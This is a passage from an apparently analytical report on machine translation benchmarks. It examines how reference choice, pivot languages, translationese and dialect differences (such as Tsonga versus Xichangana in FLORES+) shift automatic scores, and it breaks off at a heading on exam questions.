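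Besides the pivot language, the developer would need to know which release of FLORES+ the translators used, because contributors correct the dataset every year. If someone improves the Portuguese version, the Emakhuwa translations will still reflect the old wording. It would also help to know whether anyone compared the finished text with the English, as the Aragonese reviewer did.

The 2025 rules also forbid machine translation for FLORES+, even as a reference, though they allow corrected machine output in the training sentences. The French text therefore meets the rules for training data, but a new FLORES+ version drafted by machine from Spanish, as the Aragonese one was, would not be accepted.

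## How far a score moves when only the reference changes

A developer can learn from a dataset card that translators made the Emakhuwa references from Portuguese, but not how much that choice raised or lowered a system's score. The most direct way to measure such an effect is to score the same translations against two different references. Any difference in score must then come from the reference, whereas comparing whole benchmarks, such as BOUQuET and FLORES+, also changes the sentences, their difficulty and the system's output.

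That difference is the score's *reference sensitivity*. If $S(h, r)$ is the score of translations $h$ against reference $r$, it is

$$S(h, r_1) - S(h, r_2)$$

A large difference doesn't show which reference is better. It also doesn't show why they disagree, since two references usually differ in several ways.

Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, ran this test on a task that involves no translation. Human annotators had marked names, phone numbers and other personal information in customer service texts in six languages. The researchers scored two annotators' work as if it were the output of two systems, first against the official answer key and then against a key that experts had made from scratch. The first annotator's score fell from 91.6 to 86.7 out of 100 and the second's from 88.8 to 86.8, so the first annotator's lead of 2.8 points all but disappeared.

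The official key favoured the first annotator because the production process almost always kept that annotator's version when the two annotators disagreed and nobody adjudicated. The key was therefore partly a copy of the work it was used to score. A translation benchmark would have the same problem if its references came from a machine translation system similar to one being tested.

### One output, two sides of a border

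FLORES+ already had a Tsonga version from South Africa and a Chichewa version from Malawi. Ali and colleagues added Xichangana and Mozambican Nyanja, the closely related varieties spoken across the border in Mozambique. Tsonga and Xichangana share the language code *tso*, while Chichewa and Nyanja share *nya*. Before 2026, a developer testing a system for Xichangana speakers would have found only the South African text under *tso*.

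Ali and colleagues translated the Portuguese sentences with a small version of Meta's NLLB-200 and with Google's translation service. Neither system distinguishes between the varieties, so each produced one *tso* and one *nya* translation of every sentence. They scored each translation against both references. The table gives the results for the test sentences.

| System and code | spBLEU, reference from outside Mozambique | spBLEU, Mozambican reference | Fall in spBLEU | Fall in chrF++ |
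|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, *tso* | 18.91 (Tsonga) | 5.81 (Xichangana) | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| Google, *tso* | 22.42 (Tsonga) | 7.11 (Xichangana) | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| NLLB-200, *nya* | 15.59 (Chichewa) | 12.56 (Nyanja) | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Google, *nya* | 18.47 (Chichewa) | 12.37 (Nyanja) | 6.1 | 5.9 |

With the Xichangana reference, both systems lost more than two thirds of their spBLEU score but only about a quarter of their chrF++ score. chrF++ gives credit for shared letters, so many of the words that no longer matched were probably spelled similarly to those in the reference. On the development sentences, spBLEU fell even further, by 15.5 points for NLLB-200 and 18.9 for Google.

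The reference also affected the comparison between the two systems. Google led NLLB-200 by 2.9 spBLEU points with the Chichewa reference but trailed it by 0.2 points, effectively a tie, with the Mozambican Nyanja reference.

The Nyanja results are less certain than the Xichangana ones. They cover only a subset of the sentences, and Ali and colleagues don't give its size. When they compared the wording of the two Nyanja texts, they used only "trusted" segments from one of the people assigned to the work, which suggests that they doubted the rest.

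### GPT and the retrained model

Ali and colleagues also tested a GPT model and a version of NLLB-200 they had trained further. These are the spBLEU scores on the test sentences. The Chichewa column covers the whole set, so its scores differ slightly from the figures above.

| System | Tsonga | Xichangana | Chichewa | Mozambican Nyanja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 22.42 | 7.11 | 18.16 | 12.37 |
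| GPT | 21.39 | 7.46 | 15.14 | 8.71 |
| NLLB-200 | 18.91 | 5.81 | 14.70 | 12.56 |
| NLLB-200, trained further | 17.50 | 12.85 | 11.06 | 17.89 |

GPT's score fell from 21.39 to 7.46, much as Google's did, but GPT's output changed along with the reference. The prompt described each variety separately, and GPT wrote one translation for South African Tsonga and another for Xichangana, so the fall doesn't isolate the effect of the reference. Scoring GPT's Tsonga translation against the Xichangana reference would have isolated that effect and shown whether asking for Xichangana helped, but Ali and colleagues report no such score.

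The researchers retrained NLLB-200 with a new label for each Mozambican variety. The training data paired Portuguese with all five target varieties, including 43,662 examples for Xichangana and 8,164 for Mozambican Nyanja, mostly religious and news text. The retrained model came last of the four systems on Tsonga and Chichewa and first on both Mozambican varieties. A developer choosing a system for southern Mozambique by Tsonga scores would have picked Google over the retrained model, even though the retrained model came closest to what Mozambican translators wrote.

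The retrained model also writes a different text for each variety, so its results show that a developer can adapt a system to a variety, but they don't measure how much a fixed output's score changes with the reference. Its gains may come from better vocabulary and grammar, or mainly from learning how Mozambicans spell. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that automatic metrics can't determine whether the intended speakers would accept the output.

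### What changed along with the variety

Because all versions of FLORES+ contain the same sentences, Ali and colleagues say that any difference in score is due to the variety alone. Elsewhere in the paper they are more cautious, listing spelling, word choice, paraphrase and data quality as other reasons why two references might differ. The cautious version is right, since the Tsonga and Xichangana references differ in at least these ways:

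| | Tsonga reference | Xichangana reference |
|---|---|---|
| Translators from | South Africa | Mozambique |
| Translated from | English | Portuguese |
| Words containing *sw* or *sv* | *sw* 4,191 times, *sv* 5 | *sw* 42 times, *sv* 3,681 |
| Length | 52,443 tokens | 40,893 tokens |

The spelling difference alone could lower a system's score by many points. *Leswaku* in the Tsonga text corresponds to *lesvaku* in the Xichangana, and *sv* appears nearly twice per sentence. Suppose a system's 20-word translation matches the Xichangana reference except that it spells two words with *sw*. If those words are well away from each other and from the ends of the sentence, the output shares 18 of 20 single words, 15 of 19 two-word sequences, 12 of 18 three-word sequences and 9 of 17 four-word sequences. Its BLEU score is 71, although a reader would find nothing wrong except the spelling. Researchers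 could measure the effect by changing every *sw* in the systems' output to *sv* and scoring it again, but Ali and colleagues don't report trying this.

The Xichangana references are also shorter, averaging 20% fewer tokens per sentence than the Tsonga ones. If a system writes as many words as the Tsonga translators did, at most about 80% of them can match the Xichangana reference. Multiplying each of BLEU's four fractions by 0.8 would lower a score of 18.9 to about 15. By this rough calculation, length would explain about 4 of the 13 points.

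Some of the difference would have appeared even between two South African translators, because translators word sentences differently. On average, a Xichangana sentence and its Tsonga counterpart share only 9.5% of their distinct words, against 14.3% for Nyanja and Chichewa. Without a second, independent Tsonga translation, there is no way to judge how low 9.5% is. The existing references may also contain mistakes. In one printed example, a recommended half-hour in a village in the English seems to become an hour and a half in the Tsonga.

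The scores fell with the Xichangana reference, but probably not as a direct effect of the pivot. The systems and the Mozambican translators both worked from Portuguese, so wherever the Portuguese departs from the English, a faithful system should agree better with the Xichangana reference than with the Tsonga one.

Loanwords could have the opposite effect, if Mozambican translators borrow from Portuguese where systems have learned words borrowed from English. Ali and colleagues give examples but seem to have switched the two lists. They write that a reader in Tete, Mozambique, would find *matilikula*, *munisipiyo* and *dhowutori* unfamiliar and expect *regisita*, *tawoni chipi* and *dokota*, but the first three resemble the Portuguese *matrícula*, *município* and *doutor*, and the others resemble the English "register", "town" and "doctor".

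The pivot may matter most because it affects who gets hired. A project that needs *tso* translators with excellent English will find most of them in South Africa, while one that needs excellent Portuguese will find them in Mozambique. The project's managers might never notice that their choice of source language also determined the variety. A Hausa benchmark would probably have translators from Nigeria if it were made from English and from Niger if it were made from French.

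This is an inference from where people learn each language. Ali and colleagues set out to represent the Mozambican varieties, so their study doesn't show that the pivot alone would have led to the same choice. A Xichangana reference made from English by Mozambican translators would help separate the effect of the pivot from that of the variety.

Pivoting may have made some Arabic dialect references more like Modern Standard Arabic. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024) lists complaints from FLORES users that the Mesopotamian, Ta'izzi-Adeni, Najdi and Moroccan versions are too similar to Standard Arabic. Meta's translators had adapted the first three from the Standard Arabic version. A system that ignores the dialect and writes Standard Arabic could score well against such references. Samil and Adelani, who extended FLORES+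 to Sudanese Arabic in 2026, made the related argument, according to Ali and colleagues, that benchmarks can credit systems for output that local users would not accept.

### Correcting the references

Revising a reference within the same language variety is a smaller change that allows the same test. Several teams have revised parts of FLORES+, but not all of them rescored systems afterwards.

| Language | Development sentences changed, of 997 | Test sentences changed, of 1,012 | Effect on scores |
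|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Bokmål | About two thirds overall | | Harder test from English |
| Moroccan Tamazight | 384 | 339 | Rose slightly |
| Hausa | 632 | 70 | Not measured |
| isiZulu | 190 | 226 | Not measured |
| Northern Sotho | 67 | 62 | Not measured |
| Xitsonga | Not reported | 83 | Not measured |

Dale and colleagues write that the revised Norwegian text is a more challenging reference for translation from English, but they don't say by how many points. This is probably because systems translating from English produce the same anglicisms and overly literal wording that the revision removed, so their output matched the old reference more closely. If so, scores on the old version were higher because the test set had been translated from English, and correcting it exposed weaknesses in the systems that it had hidden. The Norwegian team also produced a second version in "radical"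 Bokmål, which is closer to spoken dialects than the conservative form that dominates formal writing.

In Moroccan Tamazight the scores moved the other way. Öktem, Farhi and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Tamazight Portions of FLORES+ and OLDI Seed Datasets*, corrected 36% of the sentences. Some mistakes changed the meaning completely. In one English sentence, children will tell you a story for a few pennies, but in the old Tamazight version they told it after a few steps. Most corrections were smaller changes to spelling, names, or Arabic and French loanwords for which Tamazight has its own term.

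For translation from English, correcting a third of the test sentences made almost no difference to the results. The chrF++ scores of seven off-the-shelf systems rose by 0.08 to 0.16 points, and the ranking of all nine systems tested, including two that the researchers had trained further, stayed the same. The edits amounted to only about 13.5% of the words in the corrected sentences, or 4.5% of the words in the whole test set. The systems also matched little of the reference, with BLEU scores below 10, so many of the corrected words probably didn't match their output before or after the correction.

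Öktem and colleagues also report an average gain of 0.23 chrF++ points for translation from Tamazight into English, but this doesn't test reference sensitivity because the systems translated a corrected Tamazight text while the English reference stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 44.35 to 44.29 with the corrected input.

In Tamazight, it can also be hard to define what is "correct". Dictionaries from Morocco's Royal Institute of Amazigh Culture give several forms of the verb "to give", including *fk*, *kf* and *uc*, without indicating which is standard. A system that uses one of them loses points if the reference has another. The two models that Öktem and colleagues trained further on their own corrected data gained 0.21 and 0.23 points from the corrected reference, slightly more than the off-the-shelf systems did. This may be because the training text and the reference follow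 the same conventions.

Abdulmumin and colleagues corrected test sentences in Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and isiZulu. They did not rescore any translation systems, but they scored the old versions of the corrected sentences against the new ones, as if the old versions were a system's output. BLEU was 57 for Hausa and between 71 and 74 for the other three languages. Some of the corrections were to names of places and organisations that the original translators should have left untranslated. The old isiZulu version had a protest in London moving up "the white wall" instead of Whitehall.

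The Hausa reviewers suspected that a significant part of the original translations were machine-made. New Google Translate output rarely matched the old references exactly, but it shared several of their wrong word choices. If the suspicion is right, the Hausa test had the same flaw as the answer key that Kulshreshtha and colleagues examined, and would have favored systems that resembled the machine. Scoring a few systems against both versions would show by how much.

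The number of corrections also depends on the reviewers, who changed 63% of the Hausa development sentences but only 7% of the test sentences. Abdulmumin and colleagues don't explain why. The two sets could have had different original translators, or the test sentences could have been reviewed less thoroughly. Even so, reviewers corrected just 8% of the Xitsonga test sentences, too few to explain why Tsonga and Xichangana scores are so far apart.

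### Metrics that read the source, and extra references

Many learned metrics use the source sentence as well as the reference, but a wrong reference can still lower their scores far more than a wrong source. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) took good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated sentence. For German to English, the average COMET score fell from 0.890 to 0.846 with the wrong source and to 0.428 with the wrong reference. Across all the language pairs, changing the reference moved the score more than ten times as much as changing the source.

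Replacing a reference with an unrelated sentence is a far more drastic change than replacing a Tsonga reference with a Xichangana one, and the tests covered only widely used languages. But the results show that a metric can receive the source and still rely mainly on the reference. Switching from spBLEU to COMET would therefore not necessarily remove the effects of a reference made through a weak pivot.

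Another option is to collect several references. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024) reports that averaging over several references improves metrics more than anything else tested, with diminishing returns after seven. It also reports that ordinary commercial translations make better references for current metrics than ones by translation scholars, although the scholars' translations are higher quality. The study used a small dataset in one translation direction.

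Extra references raise scores less when they come from the same translation. When Ali and colleagues added edited versions of the translators' sentences as references in the Emakhuwa project, scores for translation into Emakhuwa rose by at most 0.7 BLEU points and 0.9 chrF points. The edits probably left most of the wording intact, so output worded differently from the original translation still had few matches.

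Kulshreshtha and colleagues propose publishing each score with the range that different references produce. For NLLB-200 on *tso*, that range would be 5.8 to 18.9. The average of the two scores, about 12, would not describe the system's performance for either South African or Mozambican readers. Ali and colleagues report the two scores separately and recommend giving each variety its own label so that developers can tell which one they are testing.

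## Scores when the source text is itself a translation

Replacing the reference doesn't change the system's input, which is also a translation in most directions of a benchmark like FLORES. The table sorts the 10,100 directions of FLORES-101 by whether the source text, the reference or neither is an original.

| Example | Source text | Reference | Directions of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Swahili | Original | Translation of the source | 100 |
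| Swahili to English | Translation of the reference | Original | 100 |
| Swahili to Zulu | Translation from English | Translation from English | 9,900 |

In BOUQuET the English text is always a translation, so every test from English uses translated input. For Spanish to French, the Spanish source is an original in 250 of the 2,000 sentences, the French reference is an original in another 250, and both are translations in the other 1,500.

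### Why translated text is easier to translate

Zhang and Toral (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, summarise findings by translation scholars that translators tend to simplify, to prefer standard phrasing and to spell out what the original left implicit. Translators also carry over some of the structure of the language they are translating from. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can tell translated text from other text and can identify the language it came from.

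*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) gives an example of a translation that keeps the structure of its source. The English headline is *The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle*. The German translator kept the English order, writing that the bells of St. Martin fall silent, since churches in Harlem have problems. When linguists reworded the German as freely as they could, one of them began with the problems in Harlem's churches, which silence the bells.

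A system can translate the first German version into English phrase by phrase and end up close to the original headline. The translator may also have removed difficulties from the text. A Spanish translator would probably write that a river *se desbordó* ("overflowed") where the English said it "burst its banks", so a system translating the Spanish has no idiom to translate.

The Swahili in a Swahili-to-Zulu test should also be simpler than ordinary Swahili, but the structure it has picked up comes from English, not Zulu. This could still help a system if the Zulu translator also followed the English word order.

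### WMT's two-way test sets

Until 2018, the organisers of WMT built most of their news test sets to test translation in both directions. For Chinese and English in 2017, they took 1,000 sentences originally written in Chinese and 1,001 originally written in English, and had each set translated into the other language. They then used all 2,001 pairs in both directions, which halved the cost. As a result, about half of the input in each direction had itself been translated from the language the system had to produce.

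Zhang and Toral scored the two halves separately for the 2016 to 2018 competitions, which covered 17 translation directions, all into or out of English. Human raters had scored each output from 0 to 100 on how well it expressed the meaning of the reference. These are some of the top scores.

| Direction and year | All sentences | Original input | Translated input |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Turkish, 2017 | 53.4 | 40.0 | 65.2 |
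| English to Latvian, 2017 | 54.4 | 43.2 | 66.1 |
| English to Czech, 2018 | 67.2 | 60.6 | 74.4 |
| Chinese to English, 2017 | 73.2 | 71.7 | 77.1 |
| Russian to English, 2018 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 81.0 |

Translated input led to higher scores in all 17 directions, though in some years the difference was negligible. Rankings changed less, and systems mostly swapped places with others they were statistically tied with. Exceptions included a rule-based Russian-to-English system that rose from fifth place to a tie for first in 2016 when only original input counted. Zhang and Toral compared the ranking on original input with the ranking on the whole set, which includes those same sentences, and this overlap accounts for some of the agreement.

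*Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) avoided that overlap by comparing the halves with each other, using every system from the 2017 and 2018 competitions. In each direction, more than nine systems in ten got a higher human score on translated input. The average gap was smallest for Russian to English, at 1.65 points, and largest for English to Latvian, at 18.04. Averaged over directions, it was 4.8 points into English and 10.8 points out of English.

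The halves contain different sentences, so something besides translation could account for part of the gap. Graham and colleagues checked sentence length and found that, in most languages other than English, sentences translated from English were longer than sentences originally written in those languages. Systems translating into English scored higher on translated input even though it was usually longer. For systems translating from English, the translated input was usually shorter than the original English, which may be one reason the gaps were larger there. But English translated from Latvian was longer than original English, and English to Latvian had the largest gap.

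Zhang and Toral also found that translated input raised scores most in the directions where systems were weakest. FLORES-101 predicts the opposite for low-resource languages. However, the correlation Zhang and Toral found is partly an artefact, because they compared the score on original input with the amount by which that score fell short of the whole-set score. If the original sentences in one direction happen to be unusually hard, the score on them falls and the shortfall grows, which produces a correlation even when system quality makes no difference.

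The mixed design also affected a widely publicised 2018 claim by Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Graham and colleagues split the ratings by the sentences' original language. The human translations scored higher on sentences first written in Chinese (67.1 points, against 64.8 for the best Microsoft system), but the best system scored higher on sentences translated into Chinese from English (73.8 against 70.0). The raters saw only 92 different sentences of the first kind and 89 of the second, so neither lead is secure.

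Graham and colleagues recommended leaving translated source text out of future test sets. WMT did this for its news task in 2019. When Freitag and colleagues reworded the German references for the 2018 set, they used only the half originally written in English, but for the 2019 set they used all 1,997 sentences.

The problem of translated source text returns whenever someone reverses a one-way test set, for example by using the English passages of WMT24++ as references for Swahili-to-English translation.

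### Why BLEU gave a different picture

BLEU scores did not follow the human ratings. Graham and colleagues found that systems translating from German into English scored 10 BLEU points higher on translated input, but systems translating from English into German scored 6.3 points lower on it. Other directions were mixed. The results were still mixed when they counted only single-word matches, which reduced the effect of differences in sentence length.

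One likely explanation is that the choice of input also determines the reference. A translated input is scored against an original text, which is harder to match word for word than the translation used as the reference for an original input, because a translation's literal structure resembles system output. The translated input makes the task easier, but the original reference makes a high BLEU score harder to reach, and either effect can be larger.

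Freitag and colleagues measured the effect of the reference on its own. They took 22 systems from the 2019 English-to-German competition and asked linguists to reword the German references as much as possible without changing the meaning. Raters judged the reworded references slightly less accurate, at 81.8 out of 100 against 85.3, but BLEU scores based on them agreed better with human rankings of the systems. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, rose from 0.72 to 0.79, and on the 2018 set from 0.75 to 0.91.

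A smaller test compared a system trained only on pairs of translated sentences with two versions designed to produce more natural German. One used a second program to rewrite its output, and the other was also trained on ordinary German text paired with machine translations into English.

| System | Human rating | BLEU, ordinary reference | BLEU, reworded reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated pairs only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
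| With rewriting | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With extra German text | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

The system that people liked least scored highest against the ordinary reference. Scores against the reworded reference match people's order of preference, but the margins are 0.2 points, and the test covers three systems in one translation direction.

Ordinary references can also influence how developers train their systems. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes a system tuned for a high BLEU score against ordinary references. The system translated the saying "Tomorrow's a different beast" word for word into German as *Morgen ist ein anderes Biest*, which makes little sense.

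### Language models and translated sources

These studies tested systems from 2019 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how language models from 2025 or 2026 translate original and translated text. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 language models on translated and locally written tests, but the models had to answer questions, not translate.

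In *Lost in Literalism* (2025), human annotators marked unnatural phrasing and sentence flow in translations by GPT-4 and several older or smaller models. On average, 45.0% of the English-to-Chinese documents and 51.1% of the German-to-English ones contained such translationese. These translations should match literal references more often than natural ones. The effect on rankings may be small, however, because *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) summarises research in which COMET scores changed with the amount of translationese in the text but the ranking of systems did not.

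When neither language in a pair is English, a system can lose points even for a perfect translation. If the Swahili source and the Zulu reference were both translated from English, a perfect translation of the Swahili will differ from the reference wherever the two translators interpreted the English differently.

Results for Esperanto, a constructed language, suggest that the language a reference was translated from can affect scores more than any advantage from translated input being easier to translate. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (de Gibert and de Gibert, 2026), systems translated the same FLORES+ sentences into Esperanto from English, Catalan and Spanish. Every output was compared with the same Esperanto reference, which had been translated from English. The table gives the chrF++ scores.

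| System | From English | From Catalan | From Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertium, based on hand-written rules | 50.8 | 45.4 | 42.7 |
| A small model trained from scratch | 55.1 | 48.7 | 46.0 |
| Meta's NLLB-200, 3.3 billion parameters | 59.9 | 52.7 | 49.6 |

English scored 5 to 10 points higher than Spanish and Catalan in every row. If translated input simply made the task easier, Spanish and Catalan should do well too, especially since about 80% of Esperanto's vocabulary comes from Romance languages. The amount of training data can't explain the gap for the small model, which learned from 5 million English–Esperanto pairs and 4.7 million Spanish–Esperanto pairs. It also scored higher from Catalan than from Spanish, with only about 673,000 Catalan–Esperanto pairs. The quality of the training data and of Apertium's dictionaries may still favour English.

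The most likely remaining cause is that the Esperanto translators read the English sentences, not the Spanish ones. A Swahili-to-Zulu score may therefore be too high because the Swahili is simple, or too low because the Zulu was translated from a text other than the Swahili. Nobody has measured the two effects separately for a low-resource pair.

### Routing through English

If a benchmark's Swahili and Zulu sentences were both translated from English, a system that translates Swahili into Zulu through English reverses the translation into Swahili and then repeats the translation into Zulu. Such benchmarks may therefore make translating through English look better than it would on text originally written in Swahili.

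The hotel clerk's question about going back to the village alone shows how this could happen. Suppose the question was first written in English, where it doesn't reveal the guest's gender. The Spanish translator imagines a woman and writes *sola*, while the French translator imagines a man and writes *seul*. A system that translates the Spanish faithfully produces the feminine *seule* and loses points against the French reference. A system that goes through English loses the feminine marking, defaults to the masculine *seul* and matches the reference.

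If a Spanish speaker had written the question to a woman, *sola* would have correctly indicated her gender, and the system that went through English would be wrong. A benchmark translated from English contains few details that English can't express, apart from guesses like these, so systems gain little in score by preserving such details.

The question concerns many language models, not only those built to route through English. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model to translate words between two non-English languages. When they converted the model's intermediate states into words, they often found the English equivalent.

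*Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation* (2020) is the best-known comparison of direct and routed translation. It compares the average BLEU scores of two versions of a model with 1.2 billion parameters, one trained on translated text between many pairs of 100 languages and the other only on text paired with English.

| Training data and route | Into English | Out of English | Pairs without English |
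|---|---|---|---|
| Only pairs with English, translating directly | 31.0 | 24.2 | 5.7 |
| Only pairs with English, routing through English | | | 10.4 |
| Many pairs | 31.2 | 24.1 | 15.9 |

Routing through English nearly doubled the English-trained model's score on pairs without English, but the model trained on many pairs scored much higher still. If the tests favored routing, the advantage wasn't enough to make up for the missing training data. The experiment, which predates FLORES-101, doesn't show whether they did, because it didn't separate original texts from translations.

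*From Unaligned to Aligned* (2025) compares language models trained on groups of languages with and without English. The models trained with English scored slightly lower on FLORES-101. The paper suggests that English took the place of training text that could have linked the other languages directly, and that the models may have relied too much on English as an intermediary. This result is a little surprising if FLORES-101 strongly favours translating through English, but a model trained with English does not necessarily translate through it.

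Language models are usually better at translating from English than between two other languages, and *EnAnchored-X2X* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses this strength to create training data for language pairs without English. The researchers had models extend existing English translation data to other languages, and judged the quality of the resulting non-English pairs against the English. Models trained on these pairs improved across 72 translation directions without English.

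The method teaches a model to write text that resembles a good translation from English, and translators also produced the FLORES references by translating from English. Any gain on a test set made this way could therefore come partly from better translation and partly from a closer match to how the test was made.

The same concern applies when developers use a benchmark to choose a pivot language. *A Single Model Ensemble Framework for Neural Machine Translation using Pivot Translation* (2025) compares candidate pivots by their BLEU scores on FLORES-200 and keeps the best four for each language pair. English has an advantage in this comparison because the benchmark's sentences in the other languages were translated from English.

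None of these studies tests the hypothesis directly, and no other published study seems to. BOUQuET could be used for a small test. Where translators into an Indigenous language of Mexico or Guatemala worked from Spanish, 250 of the source sentences were originally written in Spanish and the other 1,750 had been translated into Spanish through English. The shared template should make the two groups similar in subject and difficulty.

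A researcher could translate both groups of sentences from Spanish twice, directly and through English. If benchmarks made from English favour the English route, that route should do relatively better on the 1,750 sentences than on the 250. Only about 170 of the 250 are likely to be public, and systems for these languages are weak, so the comparison might need several target languages to give a clear answer.

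### Which directions developers score

Many evaluations avoid the question by testing translation only into and out of English. When Facebook AI released FLORES-101, it noted that this approach would use just 200 of the benchmark's 10,100 directions and leave out pairs like Hindi to Thai. It can also miss large differences between models. In the 2020 comparison, the model trained on English pairs and the one trained on many pairs scored almost the same into and out of English, but on the remaining pairs the first scored 5.7 and the second 15.9.

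Testing translation only into English hides a different weakness. Alastruey and colleagues found that many existing models can make sense of languages they hardly support but often can't write them, even approximately. Their own models give usable signal when translating from about 1,600 languages but into only about 1,200.

Two 2026 studies of crisis translation use TICO-19, a set of COVID-related English sentences with human translations in more than 30 languages. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested Google, Microsoft and several commercial language models. It counted a translation as usable if it scored at least 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++. About half of the languages that aid organisations had marked as priorities had a usable system into English, but only Khmer and Lingala had one from English.

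Bansal and colleagues call their exclusive use of English a significant limitation because it assumes that every aid provider speaks English. They give Doctors Without Borders as a counterexample. A French-speaking team in Kinshasa would need French-to-Lingala translation. Microsoft led the next best system by 19 chrF++ points from English to Lingala, but the study can't show whether that lead holds from French. The 36 languages in the study form 1,260 directions without English, and the data needed to score them already exists.

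In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested publicly downloadable models on 30 of the languages. The table gives average spBLEU scores.

| Model | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, 1.2 billion parameters | 32.4 | 41.4 |
| Aya-101 | 22.4 | 33.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 7.4 | 14.2 |
| X-ALMA | 16.6 | 10.0 |

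Ticona and Anastasopoulos conclude that current systems are better at translating messages from people in a crisis than at translating the instructions sent back to them. They call the gap consistent, although X-ALMA's averages show the opposite. Some rows in their per-language results also seem to be mislabeled. NLLB-200's scores are listed as 45 into Nigerian Fulfulde, for which Bansal and colleagues found no usable commercial system, and 5.6 into Latin American Spanish. If the labels were swapped, the averages would not be affected.

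The gap between scores into and out of English is harder to interpret than either study suggests. Scores into English all use English references, while scores out of English use references in many languages, and raw scores in different target languages aren't comparable. Every test into English also uses input that was translated from English. A message from someone in Addis Ababa who needs a doctor is probably harder to translate than a Wikipedia sentence translated from English. The scores may therefore overstate how well the systems translate into English, the direction in which they appear to do best.

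On BOUQuET's dataset card, Andrews and colleagues list 1,062 translation directions for benchmarking, 548 with English and 514 without. They pair each language with English in both directions, and most with one or more other languages, often from the same region. The 514 are less than 1% of the possible directions without English, but nearly half of those listed.

The mix greatly affects an overall average. The next table applies three ways of choosing directions to the BLEU scores from the 2020 comparison. It is only an illustration, since those scores come from other languages and test sets.

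| Directions in the average | Trained on English pairs, direct | Trained on English pairs, routed | Trained on many pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only into and out of English | 27.6 | 27.6 | 27.7 |
| BOUQuET's mix | 17.0 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| Every pair among 100 languages | 6.1 | 10.7 | 16.1 |

The first row shows a tie, and the last shows one model scoring more than twice as high as another. Counting every pair equally isn't obviously fairer, since hardly anyone needs to translate Icelandic to Zulu, while much real translation is to or from English. Regional pairs like those in BOUQuET are a reasonable compromise, and a developer who needs another pair can still score models on it.

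## Tests for language models translated from English

People want language models to do more than translate, so developers also test a model's Swahili by having it read passages and answer exam questions in Swahili, then counting the right answers. These tests don't need a reference translation, because the answer key contains only letters or numbers. But if the questions were originally written in English, the Swahili test keeps their subject matter and adds any mistakes the translators made.

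How common translated tests are depends on which tests one counts. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that contain tests in languages other than English, excluding tests of translation. About 61% of the tests used untranslated text, while human translators produced 13% and Google Translate 9%. The review doesn't record which language each test was translated from, so it can't be used to determine how many came from English. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 public tests in which models write text in several languages, and only four of them were originally written in the languages tested. The two counts are compatible if most untranslated tests cover one or two languages, and developers who want to compare dozens of languages usually translate.

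### Reading questions about FLORES passages

Belebele is a reading test in 122 language versions, with 900 multiple-choice questions about 488 short passages from FLORES-200. Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain in *The BELEBELE Benchmark* that a translation company wrote the questions and answers in English, and that people fluent in English and the target language then translated them. The questions require close reading but no outside knowledge. Four of the researchers answered about 30 English questions each and got 97.6% right on average.

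A Wolof speaker taking the test therefore reads about subjects that English-language Wikimedia sites cover, in the words of the FLORES translators. The question translators noticed mistakes in some passages, especially in lower-resource languages. Bandarkar and colleagues call these mistakes rare and left them in, because correcting FLORES was outside their project. They decided with the company, case by case, how to word the questions about those passages.

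A translation mistake in a passage can make a question impossible to answer. For example, a question might ask what the police wanted in the Jinghpaw sentence where they tell protesters to organise houses. If the translator kept the English answer options, the right answer would no longer be in the passage. A model that read Jinghpaw perfectly would have to guess, while one that remembered the English article might choose correctly.

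Translation errors could have a large effect on scores. The table shows the estimated effect on a perfect reader at the critical error rates that Taguchi and colleagues found in FLORES+. The estimates assume that the reader has to guess among the four options whenever a sentence needed to answer the question contains a critical error.

| | Critical errors per sentence | Perfect reader's score, one sentence needed | Perfect reader's score, two sentences needed |
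|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 8% | 94% | 88% |
| Jinghpaw | 26% | 80% | 66% |

These ceilings are probably too low, because the question translators could see the passages and work around some mistakes. They are also based on one small re-check. Still, a gap of 15 points between Japanese and Jinghpaw could come entirely from mistakes in the passages. Later corrections to FLORES+ won't close it unless someone also updates Belebele and checks the questions again.

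Bandarkar and colleagues write that Belebele is equally challenging in every language, but they also make the safer claim that scores in other languages may not be directly comparable with English ones because of translationese.

Writing the test in English and then translating it may also favour models that work through English. Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 model trained mostly on English, answered an average of 44.1% of the questions correctly in 91 other languages. When a program first translated the passages, questions and answers into English, the average rose to 57.1%. Only German and Italian scores were clearly better without translation. Most of the gain must come from the model's weakness in the other languages, but, as with FLORES, translating the test into English also returns it to its original language.

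### Exam questions from the United States

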